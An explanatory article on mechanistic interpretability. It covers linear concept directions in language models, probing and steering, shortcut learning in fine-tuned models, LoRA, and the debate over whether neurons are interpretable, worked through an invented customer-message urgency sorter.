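# Linear representations of concepts in language models, and what they reveal about fine-tuning

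## What it means to ask what a fine-tuned model has learned

A linear representation of a concept is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers along which the concept's presence or strength varies. Researchers look for such directions, for sentiment, truth and other abstract properties of text, to study what a model has learned, including what has changed through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability examines the computation that leads to a model's outputs and intervenes in it, whereas ordinary testing compares the outputs with the right answers.

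A company that deploys a fine-tuned model wants to know whether the model will keep working when its inputs change, and an auditor may need to know whether it decides on grounds the company could defend. Both questions depend on how the model reaches its answers, and a test score is weak evidence about that. Investigating how the model reaches its answers requires access to its weights and activations, which providers of closed models often withhold.

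### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. A language model first replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

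Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the second part, a small network called an MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) likens to the model's "working memory". If $h_0$ is a token's starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ add to it, then after layer $\ell$ the residual stream holds

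$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$. The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers, and each activation consists of 2,880 numbers, so a 60-token message produces more than four million numbers.

Nobody can read that many numbers one at a time, and doing so would not help much. Barez and colleagues explain that individual units in a network often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore look at combinations of units.

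### Directions and projections

The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with an imaginary three-neuron model. Researchers give it text about cats in various contexts, average the activations, and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). The direction from the origin to that point may be the cat direction.

The projection of an activation onto the cat direction, (0.8, 0, 0.35), measures how far the activation extends along that direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the results to get the dot product, and divides by the length of the direction vector, $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.87$. If a new text produces the activation (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), the dot product is 0.40 + 0 + 0.07 = 0.47, and the projection is about 0.54. If another text produces (−0.1, 0.9, 0.4), the dot product is −0.08 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.06, and the projection is about 0.07. The large middle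 number in both activations may well encode something, but it doesn't affect the projection because the cat direction has a zero there.

The projection of an activation $h$ onto a direction $v$ is $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, which reduces thousands of numbers to one. Whether a projection of 0.54 onto the cat direction is high depends on the projections of texts without cats at the same layer. An activation can also have large projections onto the cat direction and many others at once. Interpreting projections this way assumes that concepts correspond to directions. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has stronger and weaker versions.

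### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, which here means the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been trained to chat. Each training example pairs a context with a target text. Training adjusts the weights slightly on each example to make the target more probable given the context, and often goes through the whole dataset several times. For a model that sorts customer messages by urgency, the context would be a message and the target would be the word "urgent" or "routine". The examples don't include the reason for each label, so the model can lower its training error by using any pattern in the messages that predicts the label, whether or not it is the one the developers had in mind.

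Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The most common cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. In GPT-3, an attention matrix is $12{,}288 \times 12{,}288$ and has about 151 million weights. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304 weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix at that rank, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. $B$ starts at zero, so at the first training step the adapted model computes exactly what the base model does.

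LoRA stores the whole change from fine-tuning in the matrices $B$ and $A$, and subtracting their product from the fine-tuned weights gives back the base model. After full fine-tuning, an investigator can also subtract the old weights from the new, but the difference is spread over every matrix in the model. Neither subtraction shows what the model has learned. With a rank of 4, the addition to one matrix can write into at most four directions, but the rank doesn't reveal what those directions represent, and later layers transform the result further.

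### Why a good score leaves the question open

Take the sorting model as a running example, with every detail invented. A company fine-tunes a chat model with LoRA on 20,000 old customer messages that its support staff had labelled urgent or routine. On 1,000 messages that the company kept out of training, the model gives the staff's label 94% of the time. But customers with a serious problem also tend to write angrily and at length. The model may have learned urgency, or angry wording, or message length, or some mixture. These messages, also invented, would separate the three:

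| Message | Urgent? | Angry? | Long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three furious paragraphs about a service outage | yes | yes | yes |
| "Checkout has been down since nine. Could you take a look? Thanks." | yes | no | no |
| "Your new logo is an insult." | no | yes | no |
| A friendly full-page letter with ideas for next year | no | no | yes |

The company can hardly tell the rules apart using a test set that consists mostly of messages like the outage complaint and of short, calm, routine ones. Suppose urgency, anger and length all give the same answer on 920 of the 1,000 test messages. A model that decides by length alone then scores at least 92%. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for such a rule, which gives the right answers as long as the correlation in the data holds.

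Fine-tuned models can score almost the same on a standard test but differ widely on other examples of the same task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in random details such as the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the task's standard test. But on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of these models as using syntax and the rest as using something close to a bag of words, meaning which words occur regardless of their order.

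A fine-tuned model may also learn to rely on message length. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, fine-tuned a multilingual model to detect fake news in Urdu, using a collection where fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. On a held-back fifth of that collection, the model's F1 score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. On a second collection, half real and half fake, where both kinds average 160 to 170 words, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake. Length is the obvious explanation, but the two collections also differ in topic and source, so the outputs alone do not prove that it was the whole cause. Randomly splitting the first collection into training and test data could not have exposed the problem, because fake articles are longer than real ones by the same margin in both parts.

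To measure how much a model relies on a suspected shortcut, Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, take its test accuracy on the majority group, where the shortcut points to the right answer, and subtract its accuracy on the minority group, where the shortcut misleads. An unbiased model has a gap near zero. They also built an extreme case by adding a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one. After fine-tuning on these reviews, a small model got about 51% right on a group-balanced test, roughly chance, while its base model, which had not been trained on the marker, got about 87%. LoRA did not prevent shortcut reliance in their comparison on toxic comments, where its gap at ranks from 16 to 256 was close to that of full fine-tuning.

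Careful filtering of the training data may not prevent a model from learning shortcuts either. A common precaution with models that answer questions about videos is to delete every training question that the base model can answer without the video. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the remaining questions still taught seven models to answer from the text. Without the video, each could answer at least a fifth more of the evaluation set than its base model could. This shows that the tuned models can answer from the text alone, but it does not by itself show how much they rely on the text when they also have the video.

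The company in the example should write and test more messages like the ones in the table, but this only catches shortcuts somebody has already thought of. Testing on a dataset from elsewhere can also miss shortcuts, because that dataset may contain the same ones. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found the same types of shortcut in different question-answering datasets. If the sorter has learned to sort by length, the company may not find out until it limits its contact form to 300 characters and outage reports start landing in the routine queue.

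### Four claims that people run together

Suppose an investigator finds a direction inside the sorter on which urgent messages have high projections and routine messages have low ones. The investigator would naturally report that the model "learned urgency", which could mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that urgency is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier, called a probe, can read it from the activations. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on labelled messages that it did not see in training. These have to include calm urgent messages and angry routine ones, because otherwise the probe may be detecting anger. The claim is weak because the words of the message already carry information about urgency, and a model that passes the words along will pass much of that information along too. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations can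 hold information that no later computation uses.

A stronger claim is that the model uses urgency, meaning that its answer causally depends on the representation. Reading urgency from the activations cannot establish this. The investigator has to change the urgency part of an activation while the model runs, leave the rest alone as far as possible, and see whether the label changes. A comparable change along an unrelated direction serves as a control, because any large enough disturbance can disrupt a model's output. If the label shifts in the expected way and the control does nothing, that is good evidence that the model uses urgency. Finding no effect when the direction is removed is weaker evidence against use, because the model may still rely on a second copy of the information elsewhere.

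Neither claim is about the base model, so neither supports the claim that fine-tuning changed anything. A general chat model was trained on many complaints and emergencies, so it probably already represents urgency. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant view that fine-tuning mainly draws out abilities the base model already had. Whether or not that holds for the sorter, the investigator needs to run the same measurements on both models, with the same messages and at the same layer. Fine-tuning might make urgency easier to read from the activations, or it might leave the representation unchanged and make the output depend on it for the first time. Comparing only probe accuracy would miss the second kind of change.

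The hardest claim to establish is that the change accounts for the new behaviour, and this claim should be stated as an amount because fine-tuning alters many things together. The sorter has also learned to reply with a single word, and perhaps to treat some product names as alarming. To find out how much a particular change contributes, the investigator can reverse it in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the new behaviour disappears, or introduce it into the base model and measure how much appears. In an invented example, the base model agrees with the staff on 71% of messages and the fine-tuned model on 94%, and reversing the change in the urgency direction lowers the fine-tuned model's agreement to 88%. By that test, the change accounts for 6 of the 23 points that fine-tuning gained. Introducing the same change into the base model might add 3 points or 15, because its effect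 can depend on what else fine-tuning altered.

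## Stating the claim that a concept is represented linearly

Every one of these claims about the sorter assumes that urgency corresponds to a direction in its activations. The idea comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models learned for each word. As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount, researchers found in 2013 that pairs of words with the same relation differ by roughly the same vector:

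$$\text{emb}(\text{king}) - \text{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \text{emb}(\text{man}) - \text{emb}(\text{woman}).$$

This gives a way to answer questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" One calculates emb(king) − emb(man) + emb(woman) and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly answered 75% of such questions correctly on one test, but it scored below 30% on BATS, a larger test. The original tests were also lenient because they excluded the question's own words as possible answers. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, allowed those words when they ran analogy tests on newer models.

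The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after 2022, when Elhage and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, and the weak form is that some features do.

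A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several. Hardly anything could refute the weak form. If somebody looks for a sarcasm direction and finds none, a defender can answer that sarcasm is not one of the "some" concepts that are represented linearly. The weak form is also of little use to the company with the sorter, because sentiment may well have a direction in some models without urgency having one in this model.

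### Counterfactual pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise meaning for the last step of a language model. At that step the model has turned the text $x$ into a final activation $\lambda(x)$. It also has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, and it gives each token a probability according to

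$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept. For the concept male→female, two such pairs are ("king", "queen") and ("man", "woman"). Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Male→female and English→French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

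People who say that a model represents a concept linearly may mean any of three things, and Park and colleagues show how they connect. In the subspace sense, the differences between the vectors in each pair all point the same way. Call that shared direction $\bar\gamma$. In the measurement sense, a linear function of the activation gives the odds that the output has the concept. This follows from the subspace sense in one step. When one divides the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

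$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. A probe trained on ordinary texts could do worse than this direction. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, the probe might partly detect men. The word pairs avoid the problem because each one changes only the language.

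In the intervention sense, a concept is represented linearly if adding a vector $\bar\lambda$ to the activation changes that concept without changing separable concepts. For male→female, $\bar\lambda$ must have a positive dot product with the male→female direction and a dot product of zero with the direction for a separable concept such as capitalisation. Adding $\bar\lambda$ then raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without affecting the odds of "King" against "king".

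### The causal inner product

A concept therefore has one vector for reading it, $\bar\gamma$, and another for changing it, $\bar\lambda$, and they can point in different directions. Finding one from the other requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Nothing in the training singles out the ordinary dot product as the right one. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the products $\lambda \cdot \gamma$ unchanged, so the model gives the same outputs and has the same training loss. But the angles between concept directions can change a great deal.

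Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles, and they call it a causal inner product. To estimate it, they assume that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable concept. Knowing that a word is French, for example, is little help in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

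$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The second equation turns a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it. The assumption actually allows a whole family of inner products, and Park and colleagues took the simplest one without claiming a principle for the choice.

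They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts. For every concept except thing→part, the difference within a pair lined up with the average of the other pairs' differences far better than differences between random words did. Of the 27 concepts, 22 came from BATS, the test on which GloVe did badly. The two results are compatible even apart from the change of model, because lining up better than random pairs is much easier than landing closest to the one right word.

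The interventions also worked. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As the researchers added more of the male→female vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

The evidence that separable concepts are at right angles is weaker than it looks, because almost any two random vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that rescaling by the covariance can produce near-right angles between random vectors that have no causal separability. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports this orthogonality practically everywhere, including places where it should not occur. These criticisms don't apply to the "king" and "queen" interventions, which are the better evidence for the theory.

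The difference between reading and changing a concept also matters outside this theory. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers store both probes and steering vectors as lists of numbers and easily treat them as the same thing. But changing the coordinates of the activations with an invertible matrix $A$ turns a steering vector $v$ into $Av$ and a probe $w$ into $A^{-\top}w$. A direction that reads urgency well may therefore work poorly as a steering vector.

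### What the theory leaves out

The theory covers only the last layer, because the formula for $P(y \mid x)$ applies only there. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers' activations. But most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle of the model. Lee and colleagues describe a study of truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and three other properties in a 28-layer model, where probing and steering both worked best at layer 15. Nobody has fully explained why the middle layers do better than the last one.

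The method also needs pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept without such pairs, and adds that one pair can represent several concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. dropped the requirement that a concept have a natural opposite, so that "is an animal" can have a vector. They estimated vectors for more than 900 related concepts.

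The sorter answers either "urgent" or "routine". If each label is a single token, then $\lambda(x) \cdot (\gamma(\text{urgent}) - \gamma(\text{routine}))$ is exactly the log odds of "urgent" against "routine". This would also be true of a model that chose between the two labels by message length, so the direction at the last layer only shows which answer the model is about to give. To find out whether the model used urgency to reach its answer, the investigator has to look at earlier layers and test whether an urgency direction exists there.

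### Naming the model, layer, feature and dataset

Lee and colleagues propose that nobody should ask whether the linear representation hypothesis is true in general. A claim should name one model, one place in it, one feature and one set of inputs, and say how much error it allows. It should also say whether it is about how the model forms a representation or how it uses one. In the notation used here, a feature $y$ has a linear representation after layer $\ell$, over a distribution of inputs $D$, if there are weights $W$ and $b$ such that

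$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(W h_\ell(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

If the loss is the fraction of wrong answers and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the claim means that a linear probe is at least 90% accurate. Formation corresponds to the concept being decodable, and use corresponds to the model using it.

The choice of feature can decide the result. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of the board game Othello, and linear probes classified its pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes instead classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

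Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but a linear probe cannot. Let $m$ be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The piece is black exactly when the product $mt$ is 1, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives that product. Someone who probed only for black and white might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

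Studies can also use one name for different features. Lee and colleagues compare a study of "gender" that looked at pairs such as "king" and "queen" with another that looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding a direction for one of these features is little evidence that the other has one. "Urgency" could likewise mean that the customer needs an answer within the hour, that the customer says so, or that the support staff labelled the message urgent.

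### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer two reasons why learning to predict the next token would lead a model to represent concepts as directions, at least at the last layer. Suppose a text doesn't reveal whether a person is male or female, and the odds do not depend on whether the person is royal. A model that has learned those odds gives "queen" against "king" the same log odds as "woman" against "man". By the formula above, the two differences between word vectors have the same dot product with $\lambda(x)$. If this holds for every such text, the differences must agree in all the directions that those texts' activations span.

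In real language the odds depend on other things too, so this condition is too strict to explain much alone. The other reason comes from texts that settle the question. After such a text, the wrong word in each pair should have a probability close to zero, so cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps pushing the two words apart. With the activations held fixed, this is the same problem as separating two groups of texts. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards the direction that separates them by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair, so all the pairs line up. The proof heavily simplifies the training problem and treats each concept as a yes-or-no variable, so it explains why this tends to happen but doesn't guarantee it in a real model.

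Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how closely directions line up at each moment of training in a simple two-layer linear network. Their data has two yes-or-no concepts, shape and colour, but one can put urgency and anger in their place. There is then one urgency direction among angry messages and another among calm ones, and the question is how close the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between them comes to 1. At the end of training it is

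$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how strongly urgency and anger interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of urgency alone, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the outputs the network learns to give. If $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.125$, then $\alpha_\infty = 0.6$. If the correct output depends on urgency alone, $\nu_y$ is zero and the two directions become identical. This suggests that fine-tuning on clean urgency labels could make a direction more consistent, though a pretrained large language model differs greatly from a two-layer linear network. Yang and colleagues also find that extra layers improve the alignment and that nonlinear steps weaken it.

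The alignment matters because a probe trained on angry messages has to work on calm ones. Yang and colleagues estimate its error on the calm messages as $\Phi(-\alpha s)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function and $s$ describes how well separated the calm messages are. With $s = 2$, the error is about 2% if the directions are identical, about 12% if $\alpha = 0.6$, and 50% if they are at right angles.

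Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues report a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that looked for a linear map from a subject to the thing related to it. Such maps tended to exist when the two often occurred together in the training data, as countries and capitals do, but not for rarer combinations such as companies and chief executives. Earlier work found the same contrast even though the models knew both kinds of fact well, so a model can apparently know a fact without representing it linearly. The newer study found a correlation, which doesn't establish whether frequency causes the difference.

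### Concepts that do not fit on a line

Some concepts have a different shape. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. A line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle, each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, so adding three days can be done by rotating three sevenths of a turn. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and nested rings for token position in an older type of network.

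The days of the week are represented as a circle, which needs two dimensions, so they are a counterexample to the claim that every feature has a single direction. Yao and colleagues note that the circle is compatible with the broader claim that features occupy flat subspaces of one or more dimensions. Urgency looks more like a scale than a cycle, but it might combine how bad a problem is with how soon it must be fixed, which could take two dimensions.

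Zhang and McCoy raise a different difficulty. If an activation were simply a sum of vectors for the concepts in a text, "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" would produce the same activation, because a sum ignores order. They propose that models add up combinations of a word and its role:

$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i,$$

where $f_i$ stands for the word, $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. They fitted a linear transformation of such sums to the activations of several models on sentences with one fixed pattern. It explained over 90% of the variance in models built to produce sentence vectors, and over 60% in ordinary language models. Linear probes still work on such a representation, since a linear map can recover the word in a given role. But there would be a separate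 direction for "lawyer" as subject and "lawyer" as object. A message saying that another customer's case can wait but this one cannot might call for the same kind of distinction.

### Directions or neurons

Researchers began studying directions partly because single neurons, the hidden units inside a model's MLPs, seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons. An activation is then a sum $h = b + \sum_i x_i W_i$, where $W_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that concept is present.

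Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts represented by two neurons. The values (0.5, 0) mean "dog", and (1, 0.5) mean "apple". But "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple", so the scheme works best when few concepts are present at once.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons can be understood directly, and that what looked like arbitrary mixtures were mostly related meanings that branched out from one another. In his view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline that cats and cars share. He also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with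 model size and training data unchanged. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives Cammarata's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron can have two jobs and still count as clean. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. He had much better tools the second time, so the increase reflects the tools as much as the model.

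Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. He also worries that it will be hard to guarantee that any account of what a neuron does is complete, since neurons may behave quite differently in combination.

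Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. They tested sparsity on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those MLPs raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The number is a better guide than the share to the work of explaining a prediction, because someone has to read the neurons one by one.

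Part of the disagreement arises because some researchers look at what activates a neuron and others at its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

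Even if most neurons turn out to be readable, directions will still be useful. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so each neuron has its own direction. Urgency could easily be spread over hundreds of neurons that each respond to something narrower, such as outages, deadlines or lost payments, and an urgency direction would summarise their combined effect. Readable neurons would help the investigator check what the direction summarises. If many of them responded to insults, that would weaken the claim that the direction represents urgency.

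### The urgency claim in testable form

The investigator can now replace "the sorter learned urgency" with statements that could turn out to be false. The details here are invented. In a real study, the investigator should settle them before seeing any results.

A message counts as urgent if the customer will lose money or access to the service unless somebody replies within an hour. The test set has 400 new messages, 50 for each combination of urgent or not, angry or not, and long or not. In this set neither anger nor length predicts urgency better than chance.

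The formation claim is that, in the fine-tuned sorter, a linear probe on the activation after layer 14 of 28, at the last token of the message, distinguishes urgent from routine messages with at least 90% accuracy on the test set. The use claim is that shifting that activation along the urgency direction, by the average distance between urgent and routine messages, changes the answer to "urgent" for at least half of the messages the sorter had called routine, while shifting it equally far along random directions does so for fewer than 5%.

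If the probe gets only 70% right, the formation claim is false as stated. The model might still represent urgency at another layer or in more than one dimension, or it might have a neater concept of its own, as the Othello model did with "mine" and "yours". The investigator can test any of these possibilities, but each is a new claim and needs new test messages, because trying enough layers and definitions on the same 400 messages will eventually produce a score of 90% by luck.

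## Finding a candidate direction

To test any claim about the sorter, the investigator first needs an urgency direction, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. Several methods can calculate one, and they often produce different directions even from the same activations. The best method depends on whether the investigator wants to read urgency or change it. At this stage, any direction is only a candidate, because it may track something that merely correlates with urgency.

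### Writing contrasting examples

The work begins with pairs of messages that differ in urgency and in as little else as possible. Here is an invented pair:

- "Checkout has been down since nine. Could you take a look? Thanks."
- "Checkout was down until nine. Could you take a look? Thanks."

The two messages share their topic and tone and are nearly the same length, so these properties largely cancel when their activations are compared, but their verbs differ in tense. If every pair followed this pattern, a direction for tense would separate urgent messages from the others perfectly. The investigator therefore adds pairs in which the urgent message is in the past tense, such as "My card was stolen this morning" and "My card is arriving this morning", and others in which the urgency comes from a deadline or a missing payment.

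The company's 20,000 old messages are a poor substitute for such pairs because anger and urgency tend to occur together in them, and the staff may have been more likely to label a message urgent if it was angry.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) met the same difficulty in *The Geometry of Truth* when they looked for a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 models. True statements also tend to be likely text. For statements that place a city in a country, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85. So they added the negation of each statement. The correlation among the negations was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A direction that tracks likely text will therefore do badly on the negations, so fitting on both sets together makes it much harder to mistake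 such a direction for a truth direction.

### Choosing a token and a layer

In these models, the activation at a token contains information only from that token and the ones before it, so the two messages above have identical activations at the word "Checkout". The investigator has to read the activation once it is clear from the text whether the message is urgent, but preferably before the model gives its answer.

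Marks and Tegmark found such a place by experiment. They prompted LLaMA-2-13B to say whether a statement was true, using the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They also ran the model with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored all the activations. Then they copied these activations into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last token of the prompt. The activation at the prompt's last token already encoded the answer, so they chose the end of the statement, at layer 15. The full stop was a better place to read than the word before it, where activations sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true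 or false.

For the sorter, this suggests using the punctuation mark that ends the customer's message. An investigator could also score every token in the message and keep the highest score, but a long message has more tokens that might score high by chance, and message length is one of the suspected shortcuts. Choosing the layer is easier. The investigator records the activations at every layer, fits a direction at each, and compares the directions on messages not used for fitting.

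### Keeping some messages back

Say the investigator writes 600 messages for fitting and 200 for comparing layers and methods, in addition to the 400 test messages from the claim. Both messages in a pair have to go into the same group, or the comparison will include near-copies of messages used for fitting.

A linear probe on the smaller gpt-oss model combines 2,880 numbers, so it can fit practically any labelling of 600 messages without error, even a random one. Accuracy on the messages used to fit the probe is therefore not evidence that the probe has found the concept.

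In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took several precautions against this. Their models had to find the shortest path between two nodes in a small tree diagram. The probes read each node's depth in the tree, and the distance between pairs of nodes, from the activations at the tokens that named the nodes. Before fitting the probes, they reduced each activation to its 10 leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. These kept about 90% of the variance in most layers. They fitted the probes on half of the examples and tested them on the other half, then repeated the evaluation with the nodes shuffled to see how well a probe could do by overfitting alone. They also fitted probes on five separate subsets and got similar directions each time. This agreement makes it unlikely that a direction is noise, but it doesn't show that the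 direction represents the intended concept, because a direction for message length would be just as stable.

Random splits are also an easy test, because the held-back messages resemble the ones used for fitting. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as animals and sometimes left out a whole category when fitting. The investigator could likewise leave out every message about locked accounts. Probes can do poorly on such tests. When Dawes and colleagues moved from trees of depth 1–2 to trees of depth 3–4, the probe for distance still worked well, but the correlation between a node's true depth and the probe's reading was only about 0.2 to 0.3.

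### Difference in means

The simplest method averages the activations of the urgent messages, averages those of the routine messages, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

This method needs labels but no training, and it has no settings to choose. Any systematic difference between the two groups ends up in $v$, so the two texts in each pair should differ only in the concept. The method also doesn't account for how widely the activations spread around their averages.

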